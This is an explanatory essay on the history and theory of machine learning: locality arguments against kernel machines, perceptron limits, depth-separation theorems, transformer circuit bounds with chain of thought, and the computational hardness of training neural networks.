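Some methods of the time tried to make do with few labels by adding unlabelled examples, which are easy to collect. They linked each example to its nearest neighbours and spread the known labels along the links. Bengio and colleagues proved that such a method can never divide the examples into more separate regions than it has labelled examples. A ten-dimensional chessboard with four squares along each side has about a million squares, so these methods would need about a million labels to learn its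 pattern, even though the rule "neighbouring squares have opposite colours" describes the whole board.

The proofs do not cover every local method. The counting theorems hold for Gaussian kernels, and the result about labels holds when each example is linked only to its near neighbours. Bengio and colleagues conjectured, with a supporting argument, the general claim that the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of smooth pieces in the function. They still wrote that they expected purely local learners to be insufficient for significant progress on the problems of AI.

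### Experiments with digits and toys

Bengio and LeCun compared the methods on two collections of images, MNIST and NORB. NORB contains photographs of 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. The machines trained on 25 of the toys and had to classify the other 25. In the easier version, each toy stands alone, centred on a plain background. In the harder version, the toy's position, size and brightness vary, other objects surround it, and a sixth category contains only background. The harder version's training set has 291,600 pairs of images.

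| Method | MNIST | MNIST, with distorted copies | NORB, plain | NORB, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with Gaussian kernel, on pixels | 1.4% | 0.67% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.6% | 0.70% | – | – |
| Convolutional networks | 0.6–0.8% | 0.39–0.49% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| SVM on the convolutional network's features | – | – | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The figures are error rates on new images. On MNIST, where the digits are centred and similar in size, template matching works well and the gap is small. The SVM even beat the network with one hidden layer. Adding elastically distorted copies of the training digits roughly halved the SVM's errors, so more templates helped when a person knew which ones to add.

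The SVM misclassified 43.3% of the cluttered toy images, compared with 83% for random guessing and 7.2% for the convolutional network. Bengio and LeCun explained that most pixels in these images belong to the background, so the distance between two images mostly measures how much their backgrounds differ. Training the SVM also took about 26 times as long as the network's first pass through the training set, and after that pass the network's error was already down to 16.4%.

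The comparison is not quite fair as a test of kernel machines in general, because the convolutional network was designed to treat neighbouring pixels as related and the SVM was not. A fairer comparison is with a deep network that also treated the pixels as an unordered list. On MNIST, such a network had an error rate of 0.95% after its layers were first trained on the images without labels. The SVM's error rate was 1.4%, a much smaller gap than the one on NORB, where Bengio and LeCun did not report results for this kind of network.

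### How much the functions really vary

The bottom row of the table is the best evidence about the third step of the argument. Bengio and LeCun removed the trained network's last layer and gave the network's 100 features to an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. On the cluttered toys, this reduced the SVM's error from 43.3% to 5.9%, slightly below the network's error. Only the numbers describing each image had changed, not the learning method or the task.

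How often a function varies therefore depends on how one measures the distance between inputs, as well as on the task. The category changes abruptly and often in pixel space as a toy or its background moves, but it varies so little in the space of the network's features that a local kernel can learn it from the same images. The third step of the argument is plausible for functions of raw pixels, and the result on NORB supports it in that form, but it does not hold for every representation of the same images.

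The theorems and toy problems both support the claim that a Gaussian kernel on raw inputs will not learn vision from any realistic number of examples, although no one has counted the variations in a real visual task. This claim is easy to confuse with the stronger one that kernel machines in general will not scale, which would also have to hold for kernels that measure similarity differently.

### Nearest neighbours on 80 million images

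Local methods also had defenders who hoped that more data would overcome the methods' weakness. In *80 million tiny images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how many images a plain nearest-neighbour method would need for reliable recognition. They admitted that the number might be impractically large, since even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ forms, while a person sees only about 10¹¹ frames in a hundred years. They hoped that real scenes would make up a very small part of those possible images.

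"80 Million Tiny Images" describes a dataset of 79,302,017 images, collected over eight months by entering 75,062 English nouns into seven image search engines. The images were all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, after tests showed that people could still recognize more than 80% of scenes at that size. The nouns were poor labels, since only about 44% of the images beyond the first hundred results for a word showed what the word named.

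The method worked well for some kinds of object, and recognized people about as well as the specialized person detectors of the time. But people were also among the most common subjects in the collection, which averaged only 1,056 images per noun. This fits the locality argument, since a nearest-neighbour method should do best where its examples are densest. The result also shows that with enough data, a local method can become useful on a difficult visual task, at least for common objects.

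### Kernels derived from neural networks

A larger test of kernel machines became possible when researchers worked out kernels that correspond to neural networks. Two images count as similar for a given network if, across random settings of its weights, it tends to give both high outputs or both low ones. As the layers become infinitely wide, this similarity approaches an exact formula, which can serve as a kernel. Bengio and LeCun had already mentioned the case with one hidden layer, and later work extended it to deep and convolutional networks.

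Kernels derived from convolutional networks do not depend only on the distance between two images, so the theorems about Gaussians do not apply to them. They also compare small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine the results, which gives them some of the structure that Bengio and LeCun found missing. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, replacing a Gaussian kernel with a good convolutional one lowers the error from about 40% to about 10%, as Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*.

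Adlam and his colleagues then increased the amount of data, using up to five million pictures from an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In a separate experiment, they expanded the real training set twentyfold with altered copies of its pictures. The table gives the percentage of real CIFAR-10 test pictures that each method classified correctly.

| Type of network | Its kernel, on generated pictures | Its kernel, with altered copies | Ordinary network, with altered copies |
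|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.9% (2 million) | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 83.4% (5 million) | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 89.1% (1.6 million) | 91.2% | 96.0% |

(Pooling averages the features over many positions, which makes an object's exact location matter less.)

For all three kernels, the error fell as a power law over four to five orders of magnitude, with no sign of a size at which kernel machines stop improving. The kernels with more image structure improved faster, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh later found for networks with built-in symmetries. With generated pictures, the best kernel matched the 89.0% scored by an ordinary ResNet trained on pictures from the same collection.

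The fully connected kernel is closer to what Bengio and LeCun criticized, because it doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. It reached only 69.9% accuracy with two million pictures. In earlier work, a convolutional kernel with pooling had reached 89.8% with only the 50,000 real pictures and their mirror images. For this task, a better measure of similarity helped far more than additional templates.

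A gap remains between kernels and ordinary networks, and its size depends on how the networks are trained. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee 2020) found that kernels did better than ordinary fully connected networks but worse than convolutional ones. In the table, however, the fully connected network also beats its kernel. That network was trained with large steps and a penalty on large weights, both of which Lee found make ordinary networks behave differently from their kernels. The gap probably exists because a kernel's features are fixed before training, while a network of ordinary width can adapt its features to the task.

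Adlam and colleagues also applied their kernels outside vision, to a test of how mutations affect a virus protein used in gene therapy. They beat the best published results in three of six comparisons and fell short in the other three. They argue that kernels are particularly promising for scientific data of moderate size, where people do not yet know which structure to build into a network.

The more serious obstacle was computation. Comparing every pair of pictures in CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor takes less than a minute with a Gaussian kernel, but about 300 hours with the best convolutional kernel. The table of similarities for five million pictures filled about 100 terabytes. With pooling, the work for each comparison also grows with the square of the number of pixels, so comparing two pictures at the usual ImageNet size would take 2,401 times as much work as comparing two from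 CIFAR-10. Bengio and LeCun had listed heavy computation as a separate limitation of kernel machines, and that objection has held up better than the suggestion that more examples would not help.

### Looking up a trillion words

Like template matchers, n-gram models rely on exact matches, so they treat differently worded phrases with the same meaning as unrelated. The models that Brants and colleagues trained could use only a short, fixed number of preceding words. *Infini-gram* (2024) removed that limit, allowing matches of any length, and applied the method to a trillion tokens.

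It reports that lookup can improve the predictions of neural language models when added to them. Combining the two makes sense because lookup is reliable when a passage has occurred before, however rare it is. When a passage is new, a pure lookup model has to use a shorter match and ignore the earlier words, even if they determine the answer. In Hutter's analysis, new passages become rarer only slowly as the text grows.

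### Learning the kernel

Bengio and LeCun described the SVM on network features as "a way to learn the kernel". They considered standard kernels crucially deficient because they could not pick out the relevant inputs and ignore the rest.

Suppose there are 100 independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, and only two of them affect the answer. Between two random examples, the two relevant inputs add 4 to the squared distance on average. The other 98 add 196 on average, and this amount typically varies by about 28 from one pair to the next. An example's nearest neighbours are therefore mostly those that happen to have similar values on the irrelevant inputs.

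Training can also learn a weight for each input in the distance. If the weights of the 98 irrelevant inputs fall to zero, the problem has two inputs instead of 100. At the rate n^(−4/(4+d)), halving the error then takes about three times as much data instead of 67 million times. The kernel is still Gaussian and local, but its distance now depends only on the two relevant inputs.

A kernel that learns its features in this way does not contradict the locality argument, which concerned kernels that rely on smoothness in a space chosen beforehand. Bengio and LeCun put machines with a simple learned kernel in the same category as neural networks with one hidden layer. One of the main attractions of the SVM is that training with a fixed kernel is a *convex* problem, so the procedure cannot get stuck in an inferior solution. Learning the kernel as well generally removes this guarantee.

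Weighting each pixel separately would not have been enough for the cluttered toy images in NORB, because a toy can appear in different places and no fixed set of pixels is relevant in every image. The useful features have to combine many pixels, and in the NORB experiment, a network needed several layers to learn them.

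## Shallow and deep networks

A kernel machine with a fixed kernel has only one trainable layer, like the perceptrons of the 1960s. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that such machines cannot compute some simple properties of a picture unless they are impractically large. Bengio and LeCun revived this kind of argument in 2007 and extended it to neural networks with one hidden layer. They claimed that most functions that a machine with many layers can represent compactly would require far too many components in a machine with few layers.

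### What a perceptron cannot compute

A perceptron decides in two stages whether a black-and-white picture has some property. The first stage is a set of fixed features, each of which depends on some of the pixels and outputs 0 or 1. The second stage multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold. Without any restriction, a single feature could compute the answer by itself, so Minsky and Papert limited the features. A perceptron has *order* k if none of its features depends on more than k pixels.

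Some properties need only a low order. A figure fails to be convex if and only if a white point lies on the line between two of its black points, so features of three pixels are enough for a picture of any size. Whether a figure is connected, meaning that it consists of a single piece, looks like a similar question. But Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron can answer it if each feature covers only a small region. Their proof works with a figure made of three long horizontal bars, in which a short stroke at each end joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one:

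1. If both strokes join the middle bar to the top one, the bottom bar is separate and the figure is not connected. Suppose the perceptron's sum is then 1 below the threshold.
2. Moving only the left stroke down connects all three bars, so the sum must rise above the threshold, say by 2. Only features near the left end can cause this rise.
3. Moving only the right stroke down also connects the bars, so features near the right end must be able to raise the sum too, say by 2 again.
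4. Moving both strokes down leaves the top bar separate. No feature covers both ends, so the two rises add up. The sum is now 3 above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

The parity of the number of black pixels is even harder, because at least one feature must depend on every pixel. The web page *reading perceptron book* goes through the proof. It is enough to consider features that check whether all the pixels in some set are black, since any other feature can be built from them. Parity doesn't change when the pixels are rearranged, so all features with the same number of pixels can share one weight. In a picture with t black pixels, the number of all-black sets of k pixels is a polynomial in t of degree k. The perceptron's sum is therefore a polynomial in t whose degree is at most the perceptron's order. For a picture of four pixels, the sum must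 cross the threshold each time t increases by one from 0 to 4. That makes four crossings, which require a polynomial of degree at least 4, and N pixels require degree at least N.

The weights also become very large. With features of this kind, the weights for the parity of 20 pixels range from 1 for single pixels to at least 524,288 for the feature that covers all 20. Minsky and Papert found that for some other patterns, storing the weights could take more memory than storing every figure that fits the pattern.

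They also proved that a perceptron of limited order can detect almost nothing about how the parts of a figure are connected. The only such quantity it can use in pictures of every size is the number of pieces minus the number of holes. That number is 1 for both a solid disc and a disc with a separate ring beside it, so it can't show whether a figure is connected. On a picture of 100 by 100 pixels with opposite edges joined, a perceptron that detects connectedness needs features that each cover many hundreds of pixels. Most experimenters had chosen their features at random, and there are far too many features of that size for a random selection to include the right ones.

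A small program that works step by step can solve this problem. Minsky and Papert described a robot that moves around the picture and determines whether the figure is connected while remembering only two positions.

### The worry about scale

Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the tasks became harder, and that making the machines larger seldom helped much. They expected little from experiments that ignored the obstacles a small model would meet when scaled up to a useful size. They did not object to machines that learn, but thought that fast learning requires a good deal of prior structure. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat made the same argument in 1992.

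Neural networks were popular again by 1988, when Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* with a new prologue and epilogue. They felt that people had missed the book's lesson and that history was repeating itself. That August, Minsky (1988) conjectured in *ONR Final Report 1988* that the problems of simple networks would become "increasingly serious" as experiments grew. He expected interference between different kinds of task to increase as a single, highly connected network got larger. He also expected networks to be very hard to train for serial tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

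The prediction about interference has been inaccurate. A single large language model can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and the loss of such models falls as they grow. The prediction about serial tasks has been more accurate, at least for answers that a network must produce in one pass.

Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?* that readers had taken *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had demonstrated much less. The book's main results are about machines whose features stay fixed, while networks trained by backpropagation also adjust their hidden units.

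### Universal approximation

In 1989, Cybenko and, independently, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that a network with one layer of adjustable hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy. These *universal approximation* theorems put no limit on the network's size, so they do not show that further layers are unnecessary in practice.

For yes-or-no functions of N bits, such a network is easy to build. It has one hidden unit for each string whose answer is yes. That unit has a weight of 1 on every bit that is 1 in the string, a weight of −1 on every other bit, and a threshold equal to the number of 1s, so it switches on only for that string. The output unit switches on if any hidden unit is on. The network is a lookup table, and for 20 bits it can need up to about a million hidden units.

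Barron's theorem puts an upper limit on the number of hidden units a network needs, but the limit is small only for functions that score fairly low on his measure of variation. This raises the question of which functions need a huge network if it has few layers but only a small one if it has many layers.

### Parity and addition

Bengio and LeCun used logic circuits to show that a machine with more layers can often use far fewer components. Their main example was parity. An XOR gate, which can be built from a few AND, OR and NOT gates, outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, so it gives the parity of two bits. The table compares circuits for the parity of 100 bits.

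| Circuit | Layers | Gates or units |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of XOR gates | 99 | 99 |
| Tree of XOR gates | 7 | 99 |
| AND gates, then one OR gate | 2 | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| OR gates, then AND gates, then one OR gate | 3 | 10,753 |
| Threshold units | 2 | 101 |

The chain updates a running parity one bit at a time. The tree combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one remains, so it needs only about log₂ N layers for N bits.

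Computing the parity of 100 bits with one layer of AND gates and a final OR gate takes 2⁹⁹ AND gates, one for each string with an odd number of 1s. Every AND gate must depend on all 100 bits, because flipping a bit it didn't depend on would change the parity but not the gate's output. Each gate therefore outputs 1 for only one string. A circuit with a third layer needs far fewer gates. It can split the bits into ten groups of ten, find the parity of each group by brute force, and then combine the ten results the same way.

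The last row of the table is the most relevant to neural networks. Let hidden unit i switch on if at least i of the bits are 1, and let the output weights alternate between 1 and −1. If five bits are 1, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if four are 1, it is 0. Bengio and LeCun list a version of this design whose output weights double in size from one unit to the next, and they count the huge range of weights as a drawback. Alternating weights avoid this problem. An ordinary network with one hidden layer can therefore represent parity easily, even though parity is hard for two layers of AND and OR gates and for Gaussian kernels centred on the data.

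The other example is adding two binary numbers. The usual method works from right to left, carrying a 1 when necessary, and takes one step per position. Suppose a circuit only has to determine whether adding two 32-bit numbers produces a carry at the far left. The carry must start at a position where both bits are 1, and every position to the left must have a 1 in the first number or the second. A circuit with one layer of AND gates and a final OR gate needs a separate AND gate for each starting position and each choice of which number supplies the 1 at every position to its left. That requires 2³² − 1 AND gates, or about 4.3 billion.

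An extra layer of 31 OR gates can first check whether each position has at least one 1. The network then needs only 32 AND gates, one for each possible starting position, and a final OR gate, for a total of 64 gates. This example strongly supports adding a third layer, but it doesn't support using 32 layers.

Adding layers can reduce the amount of computation even if every operation is linear. Bengio and LeCun give the example of the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. For 1,024 values, the direct method takes about a million multiplications in one layer, while the fast method takes 5,120 across ten layers.

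### From Håstad's theorem to learning machines

Johan Håstad proved in 1987 that extra layers can continue to bring such savings at any depth. For every k, there are functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with k + 1 layers can compute with a number of gates proportional to the number of inputs, but that need exponentially many gates with only k layers. Bengio and LeCun built the following argument on this theorem:

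1. For every depth, some functions have a small circuit with one more layer but no small circuit at that depth.
2. So most functions that a deep machine can represent compactly would need a very large number of components in a shallow one.
3. So shallow machines can neither represent nor efficiently learn many of the functions that AI needs.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because Håstad's theorem is about particular functions, not most functions. Bengio and LeCun also gave an informal argument for it. A deep circuit is like a product of sums, and multiplying out ten brackets with two terms each gives 1,024 products. This makes rapid growth plausible, but another short formula may exist that multiplying out does not reveal.

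The type of gate matters too. Threshold units are much more like the units of a neural network than AND and OR gates are, and they can do much more in two layers, such as computing parity efficiently. Nobody has proved a result like Håstad's for threshold circuits of every depth.

The third step assumes that useful functions are among those that need depth. In 1988, Minsky had offered a reason to believe something close to this. Claude Shannon had proved that Boolean functions of many variables generally need circuits of exponential size, yet Minsky observed that this never seemed to happen in practice. He suggested that the functions people find meaningful are built in simple ways from simpler ones, because people form complex ideas by combining simple ones. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, gave vision as an example. His conclusion, that one "may need" deep architectures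 for such tasks, was more careful than the one from 2007.

Learning can fail even when a function has a small representation. Valiant's encryption functions are one example, and parity is another, since gradient descent can fail to learn it even in a network that can represent it. A shallow network with an enormous number of units also does not necessarily need an enormous number of examples. Håstad's theorem supports Bengio and LeCun's argument about the size of some machines, but has little bearing on the amount of data.

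### Theorems about neural networks

Later theorems removed the objection about gates. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks*, used a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, rising from 0 to 1 over the first half and falling back to 0 over the second. Two hidden units of the most common modern kind, which output zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line, can compute this function. Applying it to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so 20 folds give 524,288 peaks with 40 hidden units. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend, so producing the same graph takes more than a million units.

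Telgarsky proved that, for every k, there is a function that a network with about k³ narrow layers can compute but a network with about k layers cannot approximate without on the order of 2ᵏ units.

This zigzag is highly varying in Bengio and LeCun's sense, but it is a rather unnatural function to learn. After 20 folds, changing the input by a millionth can change the output from 0 to nearly 1. There is no evidence that recognizing a face involves a function this sensitive.

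Eldan and Shamir (2016), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a network with one hidden layer can need far more units than a network with two. They used a function that depends only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can calculate the squares of the inputs in the first layer and turn their sum into the right output in the second. Each unit in the first layer responds to changes in only one direction, so a network with one hidden layer has to combine units for a great many directions. Eldan and Shamir proved that the number of units it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even to approximate the function with limited accuracy. Like the addition example, this result supports using one more layer, but not many more.

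### Depth in practice

Much deeper networks turned out to be useful for images. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, in which shortcuts carry the input of each small group of layers past that group. On ImageNet, the error fell from about 24% with 34 layers to 21.4% with 152. But adding layers eventually stopped helping. On CIFAR-10, the error was 6.4% with 110 layers and 7.9% with 1,202.

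Extra width could replace much of a network's depth. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reported an error of 4.0% on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer network, compared with about 4.6% for an earlier network with 1,001 layers. The 28-layer network had over three times as many weights, but even a wide 16-layer network could beat the 1,001-layer one.

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2014) asked whether shallow networks fail because they cannot represent the answer. On a speech recognition task, a network with one hidden layer misidentified 23.1% of the sounds, and one with three hidden layers and about as many weights misidentified 21.9%. They then trained the shallow network to copy the outputs of a more accurate group of convolutional networks, and its error fell to 21.6%. A better shallow solution of the same size therefore existed, but ordinary training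 had not found it. In a follow-up on images, however, Urban, Caruana and colleagues (2017) found that networks without several layers of convolution could not match the deep ones, even when trained to copy them.

Kaplan and colleagues found that shape matters little for language models. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers, and by their formula, increasing the number of weights by about half would make up the difference. Together, these experiments support using more than one or two layers, but they do not support the idea that performance on real tasks collapses whenever depth is limited.

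### Transformers and written steps

The question of depth returned with language models, because a transformer processes every token with the same number of layers (96 in GPT-3), however hard the problem is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can compute in one pass only what threshold circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision.

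Such circuits can add numbers, compute parity, and keep track of four cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Most complexity theorists believe that no shallow circuit can do the same for five cups, but nobody has proved it.

A model can get past this limit by writing intermediate steps, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. To find the parity of 100 bits, it can write the running parity after every bit. This reproduces the chain of XOR gates, with the same layers computing each gate in turn.

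Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if a circuit with T gates can compute a function, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute it by writing T intermediate tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, which the transformer computes by looking up and combining the two earlier values that the gate needs. The number of layers stays the same for longer inputs, though the width must grow slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of intermediate tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

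In the 2025 paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether these limits matter for networks that people train in practice. They trained transformers of different depths and widths to track rearrangements of five objects without writing out intermediate steps. The depth needed for accurate tracking grew only as the logarithm of the sequence length, so doubling the length took a fixed number of extra layers. The width needed grew exponentially with the length, which made widening the network far less effective. These results agree closely with the theory and show a much clearer advantage for depth than experiments on photographs or ordinary text had shown.

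Logarithmic depth is provably enough to determine whether a network of points is connected, which is close to the problem that perceptrons could not solve. Each round of computation can double the length of the paths it has checked. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, 14 doublings cover every possible path.

More tokens do not always mean more serial computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to write a row of meaningless dots before answering, which helped them solve problems they had failed without the dots. The dots allow more work in parallel, as extra width does, but they can't carry a result from one step to the next, as writing out a running parity does.

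The theorems also leave open whether a trained model will carry out every step correctly. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025 on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. The models did better on medium-sized puzzles than versions that answered directly, but failed completely on large ones. Critics replied that some of the required answers were too long for the models to write out. Even without that limit, small errors would have been enough to cause failures, since a model with 99.9% accuracy per move and no corrections would complete the 1,023 moves for ten discs only about 36% of the time.

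## Whether training a large network is computationally feasible

Even if a network of reasonable size can represent the right answer, training has to find the weights that produce it. Two separate arguments suggested that this would fail. Complexity theorists proved that, if certain widely believed conjectures hold, no training method can quickly solve every case of some training problems. Many practitioners also feared that gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, would get stuck even on ordinary problems. They expected it to stop at a poor *local minimum*, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although much better settings exist elsewhere.

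### Fitting a three-unit network

In *Learning in Networks Is Hard* (1987) and later work, Stephen Judd studied the *loading problem*, which asks whether a network with a given wiring has any setting of its weights that produces the correct output for every example in a list. Judd proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. Proposed answers to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding answers would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). The loading problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two thirds of the examples right. But Judd's proof allows any wiring, so the hard cases might have been confined to unusual networks.

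Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest ruled this out in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988). Their network has two hidden threshold units and an output unit that switches on only if both hidden units are on. The proof starts from a puzzle that is known to be NP-complete. A host has a list of groups of guests and wants to seat everyone at two tables so that no group sits entirely at one table. Blum and Rivest turn the puzzle into training examples, with one input per guest:

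1. If all inputs are 0, the output should be 1.
2. If only one guest's input is 1, the output should be 0.
3. If the inputs of all the members of one group are 1 and the others are 0, the output should be 1.

Suppose some weights fit all these examples. By the second rule, each guest alone switches off at least one hidden unit, and that unit can stand for the guest's table. Suppose also that guests A, B and C are a listed group and each switch off the same unit. That unit is on when all inputs are 0, so all three guests must have negative weights, and together they switch it off too. The third rule forbids this, so no listed group sits entirely at one table. Conversely, any valid seating gives weights that fit. A fast method that always trained this tiny network would therefore solve every such seating puzzle.

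The theorem assumes that an opponent chooses the examples, that the fit must be exact, and that the learner must use this particular network. The third assumption matters a great deal, because Blum and Rivest described a case in which switching to a more powerful network makes training easier. The construction by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues quickly fits any labels if the network has as many hidden units as there are examples. But such a fit may be useless for predicting new cases, and the theorem does not settle whether a learner that may use any network can learn to predict.

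### Hardness derived from ciphers

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant answered this question in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). Their result applies to any learner, whatever form its predictions take. It relies on public-key ciphers, which let anyone encrypt a message but let only the holder of a private key decrypt it.

A toy version of the RSA cipher has the public key (33, 3). To encrypt a number, one raises it to the third power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. The private key is 7, and the remainder of 31⁷ is 4 again. In practice, a number of about 600 digits takes the place of 33. The argument has four steps:

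1. Anyone can produce unlimited training examples by encrypting numbers and labelling each result with whether the original was odd or even. In the toy version, one example is "31, even".
2. If a learner could predict this label for new encrypted numbers even slightly better than guessing, an attacker could use it to recover whole messages.
3. A fairly small network with the private key built into its weights gives the right label every time.
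4. So if the cipher is secure, no feasible method can learn everything that such networks compute.

In the third step, the network has only a few layers of threshold units, because the examples also include some powers of the encrypted number, which anyone can calculate. The same argument works with other ciphers whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov studied networks closer to those of the 1980s in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2006). These networks have a single hidden layer of threshold units and an output that switches on only if all of them are on, like Blum and Rivest's network but with more hidden units. Klivans and Sherstov assumed that there is no fast way to find an unusually short line between two points of a regular grid in many dimensions, a problem that some modern ciphers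 rely on. Under this assumption, no feasible method can learn all such networks if the number of hidden units may grow as a fixed positive power of the number of inputs, however small. If the power is 1/2, for example, a network with 10,000 inputs has 100 hidden units.

These results do not imply that networks will fail on photographs or text, because the cryptographer chooses both the function and the examples. But a function can be hard to learn without being elaborately constructed. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) cites a hardness result by Das and colleagues for deep networks with random weights. Learning real tasks is therefore feasible only if they have some structure that random networks lack.

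### Parity of hidden bits

Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, labelled with the parity of ten of them, and the learner does not know which ten. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten. Each example gives an equation about which bits belong to the set, so just over a hundred examples are enough to find the set with school algebra, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

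Many learning methods rely on averages over large numbers of examples instead of treating each example as an equation. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1993), Kearns defined a class of learners that can obtain only averages, each with a small error. One such average is how often bit 7 equals the label. For hidden parity, it is always 50%, even if bit 7 is one of the ten bits that determine the label, because the other nine make the label equally likely to match bit 7 or differ from it.

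More elaborate queries help little. Any two of the possible parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, and a single query can correlate noticeably with relatively few of them. If the averages are accurate to within 0.01, a query can test at most 10,000 parities at once, so testing them all could take 1.7 billion queries.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied this reasoning to neural networks. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is also an average over examples. They asked how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights depends on which of the possible functions is the right one. If there are |H| possible functions and no two are correlated, then

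variance of the gradient ≤ G²/|H|,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. For ten hidden bits out of 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer is typically at most about G/4,000,000. Measuring so small a difference against ordinary sampling noise takes on the order of 10¹³ examples.

The bound holds for any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not help. In an experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose a random subset of d bits and trained a network with 10d hidden units to compute its parity. The network could represent this parity function, but at around 30 bits its accuracy no longer rose above chance in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from not knowing the subset. If the task is always the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network, which reads the string one bit at a time, can learn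 it. Shamir proved a similar bound for smoothly distributed inputs instead of strings of bits, where the function to be learned rises and falls periodically along an unknown direction.

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that this is strong evidence but not a proof that every form of gradient training fails. The gradients for individual examples contain more information than their average, and the right algorithm can work out the parity from them. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proved that, with specially constructed starting weights, training on one example at a time can imitate any feasible learning algorithm, including the algebraic one. Ordinary training starts from random weights, so the negative results are the better guide to practice.

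### The fear of local minima

Training a neural network, unlike training a support vector machine, is not a convex problem, and in the 2000s many researchers considered that a serious defect. In his 2007 talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun made fun of this attitude as an epidemic of "acute convexivitis".

He illustrated the problem with the smallest possible network, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, which must reproduce an input of 0.5 or −0.5. If the units are linear, the network computes w₁w₂x, and its error is proportional to (w₁w₂ − 1)². Setting both weights to 1 or both to −1 solves the task. Halfway between these solutions, where both weights are zero, the error surface is flat although the error is large. From there the error falls if both weights increase or both decrease, and rises if one increases and the other decreases. Such a point is called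 a *saddle point*, and gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves.

LeCun granted that a large network's loss surface might look horrible, but argued that this mattered less than people thought. Researchers in speech and handwriting recognition already used non-convex models because they worked better. Insisting on convexity often meant a much larger model or a training time that grew with the square or cube of the number of examples. Gradient descent was unreliable mainly when a network was just large enough for its task, so he advised making the network much larger than necessary and regularizing it. He also argued that many local minima are equally good. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so a network with 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent versions of every solution.

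His most provocative slide read, "When empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." This is unfair as a criticism of the hardness theorems, which do not imply that backpropagation will fail on handwritten digits. But it is a reasonable answer to people who rejected a working method because nobody had proved that it would work.

### Training one layer at a time

LeCun's advice left open how to train networks with many layers. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh introduced a method that seemed to make such training possible. The first layer learns to model the inputs without labels, the second layer learns to model the outputs of the first, and so on. A further round of training then adjusts all the layers together.

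Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006). Deep networks that started from random weights misread 2.4% of the test digits, compared with 1.9% for a network with one hidden layer. Unsupervised training of each layer, followed by ordinary training with labels, reduced the deep networks' error to as little as 1.2%. Such results led many researchers to believe that *unsupervised pretraining* was necessary because it placed the weights near a good minimum.

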